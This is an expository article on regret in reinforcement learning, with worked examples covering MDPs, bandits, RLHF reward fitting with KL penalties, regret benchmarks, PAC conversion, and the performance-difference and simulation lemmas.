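# Regret in reinforcement learning: upper bounds, lower bounds, and the gap between learned and optimal policies

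## Policies, rewards and learning from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn to act by trial and error. The agent, usually a computer program, observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. It then receives a number called the reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible. Engineers have applied reinforcement learning to board games, robots and self-driving cars, and more recently to fine-tuning large language models. An agent that doesn't know its environment at the start will collect less reward than one that knows it fully, and the difference is called regret.

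### Markov decision processes

The usual model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has S states and A actions. In its finite-horizon form, the agent acts in episodes of H steps. The transition probability P_h(s′ | s, a) is the chance of moving to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s at step h, and the reward function R gives the reward R_h(s, a) for that choice. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, scale every reward to lie between 0 and 1, so the total reward in an episode is at most H.

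A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state at each step. Its value J_R(π) is the expected total reward, under the reward function R, over an episode in which the agent follows π. The subscript R is needed because the same policy can have a high value under one reward function and a low value under another. An optimal policy π* is one with the highest value.

A small example has three states (start, high and low), two actions (left and right) and H = 2. Every episode begins in start.

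| Step | State | Action | Reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | left | 0.5 | low |
| 1 | start | right | 0 | high with probability 0.8, low with probability 0.2 |
| 2 | high | left | 1 | end |
| 2 | high | right | 0.4 | end |
| 2 | low | left | 0 | end |
| 2 | low | right | 0.2 | end |

We can solve it by working backwards from the last step. At step 2, the best choice in high is left, worth 1, and the best choice in low is right, worth 0.2. At step 1, going left earns 0.5 immediately and 0.2 afterwards, for a total of 0.7. Going right earns nothing immediately but 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84 afterwards. So the optimal policy goes right first, and J_R(π*) = 0.84. An agent that takes the immediate 0.5 can get at most 0.7, so it loses at least 0.14 per episode.

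The same calculation works for any finite-horizon MDP. Write V_h^π(s) for the reward that policy π can expect from step h to the end of the episode, starting in state s. The action-value function Q_h^π(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent first takes action a, whatever π recommends, and follows π from then on. The two determine each other backwards from the last step:

Q_h^π(s, a) = R_h(s, a) + Σ_{s′} P_h(s′ | s, a) · V_{h+1}^π(s′)

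V_h^π(s) = Σ_a π_h(a | s) · Q_h^π(s, a)

After the last step V is zero. Replacing the average in the second line with a maximum over actions gives the values of the optimal policy. These are the Bellman equations, named after Richard Bellman. They also show why there is always an optimal policy without randomness, because picking an action with the largest Q never does worse than mixing it with others. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, the backward recursion computes only 200 action values, while a direct search would have to compare 2^100 deterministic policies.

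The advantage of an action, Q_h^π(s, a) − V_h^π(s), measures how much better or worse it is to take that action once than to let π choose. Advantages depend on the policy, which can make them misleading. If π flips a fair coin at every step in the example, high is worth 0.7 and low is worth 0.1. Going left from start is then worth 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and going right is worth 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. The value of π at start is the average, 0.59, so left has an advantage of +0.01 and right has an advantage of −0.01. Under the optimal policy the order is reversed, with advantages of −0.14 for left and 0 for right, because an agent that acts well in high gains more from reaching it.

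### Bandits

A bandit is an MDP with a single state. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, and the textbook example is a gambler choosing among A machines, or arms, with unknown payout rates. In each of T rounds, the agent pulls one arm and sees a noisy reward from that arm alone. Its choice doesn't affect what it can do in the next round, so it only has to learn the average reward of each arm.

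In the version of the bandit problem that Chen and colleagues analyse, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so the average of n pulls is typically off by about 1/√n. After a hundred pulls of each of two arms, an agent still cannot reliably tell which is better if their true averages differ by 0.1.

In a contextual bandit, the agent also sees a context before each choice, such as a patient's record or a user's question, and the reward depends on both the context and the action. The action still does not influence which context comes next.

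### Three ways of getting data

Anyone with the table above can quickly find the best policy. The agent has to learn when part of the table is missing, and how hard that is depends on how it gets its data.

In live interaction, also called online learning, the agent plays K episodes of H steps each, for a total of T = KH steps. Before each episode, it chooses a policy based on the earlier episodes, then follows that policy throughout the episode and records what happens. The agent has to try unfamiliar actions to learn (exploration) and use what it already knows to earn reward (exploitation), and an episode spent on one contributes less to the other. In the example, an agent that settles on left after a few disappointing tries at right will never see high again.

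In offline learning, the agent cannot try actions itself. It must produce a policy from a fixed log of what some other policy did, perhaps in past medical treatment or an earlier advertising campaign. If the logged policy always went left, even a million episodes contain no information about high. Such data lack coverage of the states that a good policy would visit.

With a simulator, the agent can name any state, action and step and receive a random next state, as often as it likes and in any order, so it could query high directly without first having to reach it. Few real environments offer this, but the setting is useful in theory because it separates the difficulty of estimating an unknown probability from the difficulty of reaching a state where the agent can observe it.

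Theorems about all three settings use the same notation for rates of growth. For positive quantities, f = O(g) means f is at most a constant times g, f = Ω(g) means f is at least a constant times g, and f = Θ(g) means both hold. The constant cannot depend on S, A, H or T. A tilde, as in Õ(√T), means the expression also omits logarithmic factors, so 5√T · log T is Õ(√T). This notation is useful for comparing how losses grow but poor for predicting their size, since the omitted logarithm alone is about 14 at a million steps.

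### Learning a reward from comparisons

Chen and colleagues assume for most of their results that the agent knows the reward function and has to learn only the transition probabilities. They regard this as a simplification, since an agent that observes its rewards can estimate them with little extra trouble. Rewards are harder to obtain for language models, because nobody can write down a formula for how good an answer is and readers do not observe a numerical score. Readers can, however, say which of two answers they prefer.

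Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such judgments into a reward function and then trains a policy on it. In the simplest formulation, the problem is a contextual bandit in which the prompt x is the context and the whole answer y is a single action. The algorithm has to learn only the reward R(x, y), because there are no transitions. The procedure has four stages.

Learning from human comparisons starts with a language model that developers have trained on text and then fine-tuned on examples of good answers. This model is the reference policy π_ref, which gives a probability π_ref(y | x) to every possible answer y to a prompt x.

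Developers next collect comparisons. A model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a human annotator (or sometimes another model) marks the better one. Developers may collect comparisons once, which gives a fixed dataset, or keep collecting them as the policy improves, which is a form of live interaction.

The third stage fits a reward function. This requires an assumption about how rewards produce choices, and the common one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ a logistic function of the difference in reward:

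P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)]))

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward difference of 1 gives the better answer a 73 percent chance of winning, a difference of 2 gives 88 percent, and a difference of 4 gives 98 percent. Annotators in this model make mistakes mostly when the rewards are close.

The learned reward R̂ is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the function that makes the recorded choices most probable. For a single pair of answers, if 73 of 100 annotators prefer the first, the estimated difference in reward is log(73/27), or about 0.99. If all 100 prefer it, the estimate is infinite, which is one reason theorems about RLHF tend to assume a known limit on the size of rewards. In practice, researchers fit a neural network to comparisons across many prompts and use it to estimate the rewards of answers that no annotator has seen.

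Comparisons also don't fully determine the reward. As Chen and colleagues point out, one can add any amount c(x) to the reward of every answer to a prompt x without changing the choices the model predicts, because the formula uses only differences between rewards for answers to the same prompt. This doesn't affect regret, since the shift changes the value of every policy by the same amount.

### Optimising with a KL penalty

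In the last stage the developers look for a policy that scores well under R̂ and stays close to the reference policy. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions π and π_ref over answers it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. It becomes infinite if π gives any probability to an answer that π_ref rules out entirely. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, since exchanging the two distributions generally changes the result. The quantity to maximise, averaged over prompts, is then

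E_{y∼π}[R̂(x, y)] − (1/η) · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))

where η sets how much the penalty counts. A large η means a weak pull toward the reference policy. (Many authors write β for 1/η.) Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, state that nearly all practical RLHF for language models uses this objective. They give two reasons for the penalty: training without it tends to be unstable, and fine-tuning can damage abilities that the model had acquired earlier. For problems with several steps they subtract a penalty of the same kind at every step of the episode.

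This problem has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of η times the learned reward and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

π_η(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(ηR̂(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all answers. Solving this formula for R̂ and substituting the result into the penalised objective gives (1/η) · [log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π_η)]. The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π_η, so π_η maximises the objective. Any other policy π falls short of this maximum by exactly KL(π ‖ π_η)/η.

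Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under the reference policy and learned rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1.

| η | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Average learned reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the reference policy) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 1.41 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.30 |

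As η grows, the policy moves from the reference toward the answer with the highest learned reward. For any finite η, it keeps some probability on every answer the reference policy could give, so it does not maximise the expected reward J alone, even when R̂ is perfectly accurate.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because there are far too many possible answers. Developers approximate the optimal policy by gradually adjusting the model's parameters. An alternative, direct preference optimisation, rearranges the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, then fits the policy directly to the comparisons. This method doesn't need Z(x), which cancels because it is the same for both answers to a prompt.

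The exponential makes the trained policy sensitive to errors in R̂. Suppose that answer 3 in the table has a true reward of 0 instead of the estimated 1, and that the other two estimates are right. The reference policy then has a true value of 0.15. With η = 1, the trained policy has a true value of 0.18, a small improvement despite the error. With η = 5, its true value drops to about 0.10, below the reference policy's, even though its average learned reward has more than tripled.

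## What regret measures, and against which benchmark

The last example compared a trained policy with the reference policy it started from. Regret compares a policy with the best one available. The loss of a policy π against an optimal policy π* is its suboptimality gap:

J_R(π*) − J_R(π)

In the three-state example, the gap is 0.25 for an agent that flips a fair coin at every step and 0.14 for one that goes left first and then acts well. The gap is never negative, and it is zero only for optimal policies.

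Researchers also call the gap simple regret, especially when an agent recommends a single choice after it finishes learning. *X-Armed Bandits* (2010) notes that many real decision makers care only about that recommendation. For example, an engineer who trains a robot in simulation does not mind how often the simulated robot falls.

### Cumulative regret

Losses along the way do matter when the agent learns on real patients or customers. Its policy changes from episode to episode, and each one may cost something. Cumulative regret adds up these costs over K episodes. Chen and colleagues define it as

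Regret(K) = Σ_{k=1}^{K} [V*(s_1^k) − V^{π^k}(s_1^k)]

where s_1^k is the state in which episode k begins, π^k is the policy the agent follows in that episode, and V* is the value of an optimal policy. If every episode begins in the same state, this is just the sum of the suboptimality gaps.

Suppose the agent in the example flips coins for 10 episodes, goes left first for the next 20, and then follows the optimal policy for 70. Its regret is 10 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.14 = 5.3, or 0.053 per episode. If it keeps to the optimal policy, the total stays at 5.3 and the average shrinks toward zero. An agent that settles on going left loses 0.14 in every episode, so its regret grows in proportion to K. Regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than K, so the average loss per episode tends to zero.

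Regret includes both the reward lost by exploring and the reward lost by exploring too little. It can't be calculated from the agent's own records, because it depends on V*, which the agent doesn't know. Researchers can calculate it for test problems they have already solved, and for other problems they prove bounds on it.

### Why the definition uses expected reward

An agent that goes right first in the example may reach high and earn 1, which is more than the optimal policy's average of 0.84, or it may reach low and earn 0.2. Neither outcome changes how good the policy is. Chen and colleagues therefore define regret for bandits using mean rewards, which removes the noise and ensures that regret is never negative.

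Other definitions keep some of the noise in the rewards. *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) considers agents that run without a fixed episode length and defines regret as Σ_t (λ* − r_t), where λ* is the best policy's long-run average reward and r_t is the reward the agent actually receives at step t. A lucky agent can therefore have negative regret for a while.

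In bandits, one can also compare the agent's realised total with that of whichever arm happened to do best. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses fair coins to show the flaw in this benchmark. If every arm is a fair coin, no choice is a mistake. But over 10,000 rounds with two coins, the luckier coin will land heads about 5,028 times on average, while any agent can expect only 5,000. The agent appears to lose about 28 heads purely by chance, and this apparent loss grows like √T.

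Because of such fluctuations, no algorithm can in general keep the expected value of this version below order √T, according to *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012). Measured against the arm that is best on average, the expected loss can grow as slowly as log T. The bandit literature calls this expected loss pseudo-regret, and it is the expectation of the regret that Chen and colleagues define.

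Even when regret is defined using mean rewards, it is random because the agent chooses its policies from noisy data. Some theorems bound its expected value. Others give a high-probability bound, which regret exceeds with probability at most δ. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) proves that an algorithm can satisfy a high-probability bound and still have expected regret that grows linearly. For instance, if the algorithm learns nothing in 1 percent of runs, those runs add a fixed amount per episode to expected regret.

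### Counting pulls in a bandit

In a bandit, regret depends only on how often the agent pulls each arm. Write r(a) for the mean reward of arm a, r* for the largest mean, and Δ(a) = r* − r(a) for the gap of the arm. If the agent pulls arm a_t in round t, then

Regret(T) = T·r* − Σ_t r(a_t) = Σ_t Δ(a_t)

Every pull of the same arm contributes the same gap. If N_T(a) is the number of times the agent pulls arm a in T rounds, we can group the rounds by arm and get

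Regret(T) = Σ_a Δ(a) · N_T(a)

Here is a case with three arms and 1,000 rounds.

| Arm | Mean reward | Gap | Pulls | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 850 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 130 | 13 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 20 | 10 |
| Total | | | 1,000 | 23 |

Pulling only arm 1 would earn 700 on average, and these pulls earn 677, so the regret is 23. The agent pulled arm 2 more than six times as often as arm 3 but lost only slightly more on it, because each pull of arm 2 loses much less on average. A bandit algorithm's expected regret is the expected number of pulls of each inferior arm times the average loss per pull, summed over those arms. Bounding the expected number of pulls of each inferior arm is therefore enough to bound the expected regret. MDPs are harder because the loss from an action also depends on what the agent does next.

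### Origin of the term

Writers on decision theory usually trace regret to the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1951 proposed comparing the outcome of a decision with the best outcome available in the same state of the world. Herbert Robbins made a similar comparison for repeated choices. A 2024 memoir from the National Academy of Sciences lists sequential experimentation and bandits among the research areas Robbins created between 1951 and 1956.

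Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, imagined a player who may toss either of two coins and receives a dollar for each head. He subtracted the player's average earnings per toss from those of the better coin and described the difference as a loss due to ignorance. A player who picks a coin at random and keeps it can lose up to 50 cents per toss on average. One who stays with a coin after heads and switches after tails loses at most 17.2 cents per toss in the long run. That rule loses the most when one coin never lands heads and the other lands heads 58.6 percent of the time.

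Robbins also gave a rule whose average loss tends to zero for any two coins. The player tosses the coin with the better record, except at preset, increasingly rare times reserved for one coin or the other. In today's terms, this rule has sublinear regret, though Robbins did not use the word "regret". Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, used it, in quotation marks, for the expected total loss over n trials. They wrote this loss as a sum over arms of each arm's gap times its expected number of pulls. They thought clinical trials a worthier setting than slot machines. In a trial, each pull of an inferior arm means that a patient receives an inferior treatment.

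Reinforcement learning researchers later adopted regret as a measure, with policies in place of arms. Chen and colleagues name UCRL (2006) and UCRL2 (2010) as notable early algorithms that applied Lai and Robbins's confidence-bound method to the field.

### Bayesian and minimax regret

The definition so far gives the regret of one learning algorithm in one problem. Because the agent doesn't know which problem it faces, researchers also need to judge an algorithm across many problems. In *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality*, Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues (2024) write Regret(π, θ) for the regret in problem θ of a learning rule π, which covers everything the agent does in response to its experience. Bayesian regret is the average of Regret(π, θ) over a prior, a probability distribution over problems. A rule's worst-case regret is its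 highest regret in any problem θ, and minimax regret is the smallest worst-case regret that any rule, including a randomised one, can achieve. Robbins had already asked for the minimax rule for his two coins but did not find it.

A problem with a single decision shows the difference. A doctor has one patient and two drugs. The known drug cures half of all patients, and the new one cures either everyone or no one. The regrets are as follows.

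| Choice | If the new drug works | If the new drug fails |
|---|---|---|
| Known drug | 0.5 | 0 |
| New drug | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either, with equal probability | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the prior gives the new drug a 90 percent chance of working, choosing it has a Bayesian regret of 0.05, although the regret is 0.5 if the drug fails. The minimax choice is to randomise equally, which has a regret of 0.25 whether the drug works or fails.

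Under a prior of 50 percent, no choice has a Bayesian regret below 0.25, which equals the minimax regret. Bongole and colleagues prove more generally that if regret is bounded, and the states, actions and possible problems are finite in number, the lowest achievable Bayesian regret under the least favourable prior equals the minimax regret. They prove the same for some infinite classes of problems, provided that the class is compact and regret varies continuously with the problem. This makes priors useful even to researchers who care only about the worst case. If every algorithm has high Bayesian regret under some prior, then each algorithm has high regret in at least one problem.

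### Hindsight and swap regret

In an adversarial bandit, an opponent may choose any sequence of rewards, so the arms need not have fixed mean rewards that determine which is best. The usual benchmark, as in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (2016), is the highest total reward that any single arm would have given over the whole sequence.

The best single arm may be a weak benchmark. Suppose arm 1 gives a reward of 1 in odd rounds and 0 in even rounds, and arm 2 does the reverse. Over 100 rounds, either arm alone earns 50, so an agent that earns 50 has zero regret. An agent that alternates correctly earns 100 and has a regret of −50.

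Swap regret comes from the study of repeated games. For each action i, it asks how much the agent would have gained by playing some other action j every time it played i, and adds up the largest such gains:

Swap regret = Σ_i max_j Σ_{t: a_t = i} [r_t(j) − r_t(i)]

where r_t(i) is the reward that action i would have earned in round t. An agent that alternates the wrong way in the example earns nothing. Its regret against the best single arm is 50, but its swap regret is 100, because exchanging the two arms throughout would have earned 100. Swap regret is never negative, since j may equal i. Game theorists use it to compute correlated equilibria, which are patterns of joint play in which no player can gain by such a substitution.

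In an episodic MDP with fixed transitions and rewards, π* is the best fixed policy in expectation, and switching between policies does no better on average. Cumulative regret, which compares the learner with π*, therefore already uses the right benchmark.

### From regret to a single good policy

A probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee applies to the policy an agent learns, regardless of its losses during learning. In the form that Chen and colleagues use, the agent must, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a policy whose suboptimality gap is at most ε. The number of samples this takes is the sample complexity.

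An algorithm with low cumulative regret can meet such a guarantee with almost no extra work. Suppose that all episodes begin in the same state and that the algorithm's expected regret over K episodes is at most B(K). After the last episode, the agent picks one of the K policies it has used, each with probability 1/K, and recommends it. Call the gap of this policy X. Its expectation is the average gap of all K policies:

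E[X] = E[Regret(K)] / K ≤ B(K) / K

Since X is never negative, we can apply Markov's inequality. It states that a nonnegative quantity exceeds a threshold c with probability at most its expectation divided by c. With c = B(K)/(Kδ), we get

P(X > B(K)/(Kδ)) ≤ δ

With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap of the recommended policy is at most B(K)/(Kδ). If B(K) = C√K, this bound is C/(δ√K), and the agent needs C²/(ε²δ²) episodes to reduce it to ε. For random starting states, Chen and colleagues add a dummy step at the start of each episode, with one action and zero reward, that leads to a randomly drawn starting state. The same proof then applies to episodes of H + 1 steps.

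The random choice matters because a regret bound limits the sum of the gaps but not any particular gap, so the last policy may be bad. For example, an algorithm could follow the worst policy in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and an optimal one in all others. Its regret would grow no faster than H√K, but after exactly a million episodes its latest policy would be the worst.

High confidence requires many episodes under this conversion, because the number needed scales with 1/δ². With C = 20 and ε = 0.1, the agent needs 4 million episodes for 90 percent confidence but 400 million for 99 percent. *Optimistic Q-learning for average reward and episodic reinforcement learning* (2024) describes a method that needs fewer. The agent runs the algorithm just long enough to succeed with probability 2/3, repeats this about 3 log(1/δ) times, estimates the value of each resulting policy and keeps the best.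 With the same C and ε, 99 percent confidence then takes 14 runs of 360,000 episodes, or about 5 million in total, plus the episodes needed to compare the policies.

The same random draw works for agents that learn from comparisons. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) proves a version for dueling regret, which counts the losses of both policies when the agent runs two at a time and learns which one won. (That is a way of scoring the agent, and has nothing to do with the idea that people's comparisons themselves reflect regret.)

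Instance-dependent regret bounds are sharper for easy problems because they take account of features such as the gaps between arms. However, *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that one can't simply convert them into sample complexity bounds. The agent doesn't know these features in advance, so it can't tell when its average regret has become small enough to stop.

### What a regret bound leaves open

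Dann and colleagues use a stronger PAC guarantee, which limits the total number of episodes in which the gap exceeds ε over a run of unlimited length. They prove that no algorithm can have both a finite limit of this kind, for small ε, and sublinear expected regret on all two-armed bandits. An arm that looks worse may have returned low rewards by chance, so an agent with sublinear regret in every problem has to keep trying it, however rarely. If the arm is in fact worse by more than ε, each trial adds to that total. This doesn't contradict the conversion above, which only guarantees one good policy at a chosen time.

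Dann and colleagues also point out that a few severe mistakes and many small ones can add up to the same regret. Regret is 100 whether a hundred patients each lose 1 unit of return or ten thousand each lose 0.01. A doctor would want to know which had happened. PAC guarantees have a different weakness. An agent that loses ε/2 in every episode can satisfy one even though its regret grows linearly.

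"Unifying PAC and Regret" proposes a guarantee called Uniform-PAC, which limits the number of episodes in which the policy is more than ε worse than optimal, for every ε at once. An algorithm that satisfies it converges to optimal policies with high probability. If the limit grows like 1/ε², the algorithm also has a high-probability regret bound of order √K, up to logarithmic factors. The paper gives such an algorithm, so one algorithm can have both properties as long as the regret bound may fail with probability δ.

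Converting an ordinary PAC guarantee into a regret bound gives a worse rate than √K. As *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) explains, the agent can find an ε-optimal policy and then follow it for the remaining episodes. If finding it takes C/ε² episodes, the regret is at most about HC/ε² + εK, since each episode adds at most H. The best ε is of order K^(−1/3), which makes the total of order K^(2/3). Over a million episodes, K^(2/3) is 10,000 while √K is 1,000. Dann and colleagues prove that the PAC guarantee alone doesn't imply a better rate.

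### Cases in which zero regret is misleading

Many algorithms search only a limited class of policies, and researchers often compare them with the best policy in that class. Suppose the class in the three-state example contains only "always left", which earns 0.50 per episode, and "always right", which earns 0.36. An agent that always goes left has zero regret within the class, but it earns 0.34 less per episode than the optimal policy. More data can bring an agent closer to the best policy in its class, but reducing the 0.34 gap requires a larger class.

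The KL-penalised objective also changes the benchmark. An agent with zero regret on that objective has found π_η, which can still fall well short of the highest reward. In the earlier three-answer table, the policy for η = 1 has a suboptimality gap of 0.62 even if the learned rewards are correct.

The size of regret also depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by ten makes every gap ten times larger, though the agent's behaviour and the ranking of policies may be the same. A regret of 50 therefore means little without the range of possible rewards. Dividing by the optimal value corrects for this scaling, but not for a constant added to every reward. A gap of 0.14 is 17 percent of an optimal value of 0.84, but if we add 10 to the reward at each of the two steps, it is less than 1 percent of 20.84. It's safer to divide by the difference between the best and worst policies,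 which is 0.52 in both cases and gives a relative loss of 27 percent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons do fix the scale, because each difference in reward implies a definite chance of winning. Multiplying those rewards by ten would describe annotators who almost never make mistakes.

A regret bound applies only to the reward function used to calculate it, so an agent can also have zero regret and follow a bad policy when that reward is wrong. Suppose the learned reward R̂ gives 0.3 instead of 1 for going left in high, and is otherwise correct. The best policy under R̂ goes left first and earns 0.70. An agent that follows it has zero regret under R̂ but loses 0.14 per episode under the true reward. If R̂ had the opposite sign to the true reward everywhere, an agent with zero regret under R̂ would follow the worst policy and lose 0.52.

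The benchmark policy must start where the episode starts, because a comparison from the agent's current state can miss earlier mistakes. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors and then spends 100 steps in the room behind the one it picked, with no way back. One room gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives 0.1. If the agent picks the worse room, its regret for the episode is 100 − 10 = 90. But once the agent is inside, no policy can collect more than 10, and the agent collects 10, so comparing it with the best policy from its current state shows no loss at any step in the room. That comparison shows the loss only if it includes the step at the door.

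We can count a regret of 90 when the agent enters and nothing afterwards, or 0.9 for each of the 100 steps inside. Both are correct, but Osband and Van Roy warn against mixing them. They suspect that this kind of double counting undermines the argument for a lower bound that Bartlett and Tewari published in 2009. That argument counts the full future loss from a bad decision at every step, even though in many of those steps the agent is incurring a loss that was already counted.

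In episodic learning, the agent returns to the doors at the start of the next episode and can choose differently. If it never returns, its regret against a benchmark that starts at the doors grows by 0.9 with every step.

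## How errors at single steps add up to the loss of a whole episode

In the last example, the agent that picked the worse room lost 90 from that decision and nothing from the hundred steps that followed. The performance difference lemma splits the difference in value between any two policies in the same way, into one contribution per step, without counting any loss twice.

### The performance difference lemma

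Take two policies π and π′ in the same MDP, and let E_{π′} denote the average over episodes in which the agent follows π′. Then

J_R(π′) − J_R(π) = Σ_{h=1}^{H} E_{π′}[A_h^π(s_h, a_h)]

The advantages are those of π, but the states and actions are the ones that occur under π′.

The proof takes a few lines. By the Bellman equations, Q_h^π(s_h, a_h) is the expected value of R_h(s_h, a_h) + V_{h+1}^π(s_{h+1}). Subtracting V_h^π(s_h) gives the advantage, so the right-hand side equals

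E_{π′}[Σ_h (R_h(s_h, a_h) + V_{h+1}^π(s_{h+1}) − V_h^π(s_h))]

Every value from step 2 to step H appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel, and the value after the last step is zero. That leaves the total reward of the episode minus V_1^π(s_1), whose expectation is J_R(π′) − J_R(π).

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved the lemma for discounted problems. These have no last step and multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ below 1, so 1/(1 − γ) replaces H. Versions for H-step episodes are now widespread, according to *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023), which proves one for rewards counted from any step onward.

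The two policies can swap roles, so we can calculate the same gap in two ways. In the three-state example, the optimal policy beats the coin-flipping policy by 0.25.

| State | Chance that the optimal policy visits | Coin-flipper's advantage for the optimal action | Chance that the coin-flipper visits | Average loss from one coin flip followed by optimal play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | −0.01 | 1 | 0.07 |
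| high | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| low | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| Weighted total | | 0.25 | | 0.25 |

Mixing the two calculations gives wrong answers. Consider a policy that goes left from start and right in both high and low. It earns 0.7 and visits only start and low. Switching to right in start and leaving the rest of the policy unchanged would earn 0.36, which is 0.34 less, and in low the policy already takes the better action. No single change helps in any state it visits, but it still earns 0.14 less than the optimal policy. The lemma also includes high, where going left has an advantage of 0.6. The optimal policy reaches high with probability 0.8, so the difference is −0.34 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.14.

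Kakade and Langford call this a measure mismatch. An algorithm that improves its policy from its own experience learns about advantages in the states it visits, but its gap depends on advantages in the states an optimal policy visits. They bound the gap by the average gain still available on the policy's own states, times 1/(1 − γ), times the largest ratio, over all states, of the optimal policy's visit frequency to the current policy's. In the example this ratio is infinite because the current policy never visits the state high. They propose starting the agent from a wide range of states, which keeps the ratio finite. Online algorithms that cannot choose where to start use exploration bonuses to draw the agent toward unfamiliar states.

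### Errors in a model of the environment

A model-based algorithm estimates the transition probabilities and then, as Chen and colleagues describe it, plans as if the estimates were accurate. The simulation lemma, which researchers trace to *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002), bounds the loss caused by errors in those estimates. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains that a simulation lemma compares one policy in two MDPs, while the performance difference lemma compares two policies in one MDP.

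Let P̂ be the estimated transition probabilities and V̂, Q̂ and Ĵ the values they imply, with the rewards unchanged. For any state and action at step h,

Q_h^π − Q̂_h^π = Σ_{s′} (P_h − P̂_h)(s′) · V_{h+1}^π(s′) + Σ_{s′} P̂_h(s′) · (V_{h+1}^π − V̂_{h+1}^π)(s′)

The first sum is the error that step h introduces. The second is the error from later steps, averaged over the next states that the model predicts. Expanding the second sum in the same way until the episode ends gives

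J_R(π) − Ĵ_R(π) = Σ_h E_{π,P̂}[Σ_{s′} (P_h − P̂_h)(s′ | s_h, a_h) · V_{h+1}^π(s′)]

Now suppose that, for every state and action, the model puts at most a probability ε on the wrong next states. The value after step h lies between 0 and H − h, so misplacing a probability ε there changes the expected reward by at most ε(H − h). Summing over the steps gives

|J_R(π) − Ĵ_R(π)| ≤ ε · H(H − 1)/2

One factor of H is the number of steps at which the model can be wrong, and the other is the reward still at stake when it is. Jamieson, in lectures on statistical reinforcement learning from 2026, writes the discounted version as an exact identity:

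Q^π − Q̂^π = γ(I − γP̂^π)⁻¹ (P − P̂)V^π

The inverse matrix adds up all future steps and contributes a factor of up to 1/(1 − γ). V^π contributes another.

For example, a machine earns 1 per step for 100 steps, but after each step it breaks down permanently with probability 0.001. A model that leaves out breakdowns predicts a total of 100. The true expected total is 95.2, so the error is 4.8, which is within the bound of 4.95.

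The bound is much looser when errors are large. With ε = 0.05 it allows an error of 247.5, though no policy can earn more than 100. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) criticizes the original bound for the same reason when the discount factor is close to 1, and derives a version that is as tight as possible. In the finite-horizon case, we can get a better bound by running the real process and the model side by side, coupled so that they agree on every state up to step h with probability at least (1 − ε)^(h−1). The expected rewards at that step then differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^(h−1). Over 100 steps this adds up to 80.1 for ε = 0.05, which is exactly the model's error if the machine breaks down with that probability.

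A learner that plans in the model can lose up to twice the simulation error, because the model's value estimate may be too low for the optimal policy and too high for the one the learner picks. The simple bound on its suboptimality gap is therefore εH(H − 1). An error of ε in each reward does less harm to a fixed policy's value, shifting it by at most εH, because it doesn't change where the agent goes.

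### Copying an expert

A learner can also copy an expert instead of learning from rewards. In behaviour cloning, it trains on recorded pairs of states and expert actions, as in any prediction problem. This is difficult because the learner's own actions determine which states it sees next.

Suppose an expert earns a reward of 1 at each of 100 steps, and a copy of the expert errs with probability 0.001 at each step. If an error forfeits the reward at that step and all later ones, the copy earns the reward at step h only if it has made no error through step h, which has probability 0.999^h. Its expected loss is Σ_h (1 − 0.999^h), or about 4.9. If each error forfeits only the reward at its own step, the same error rate gives an expected loss of 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, almost fifty times smaller.

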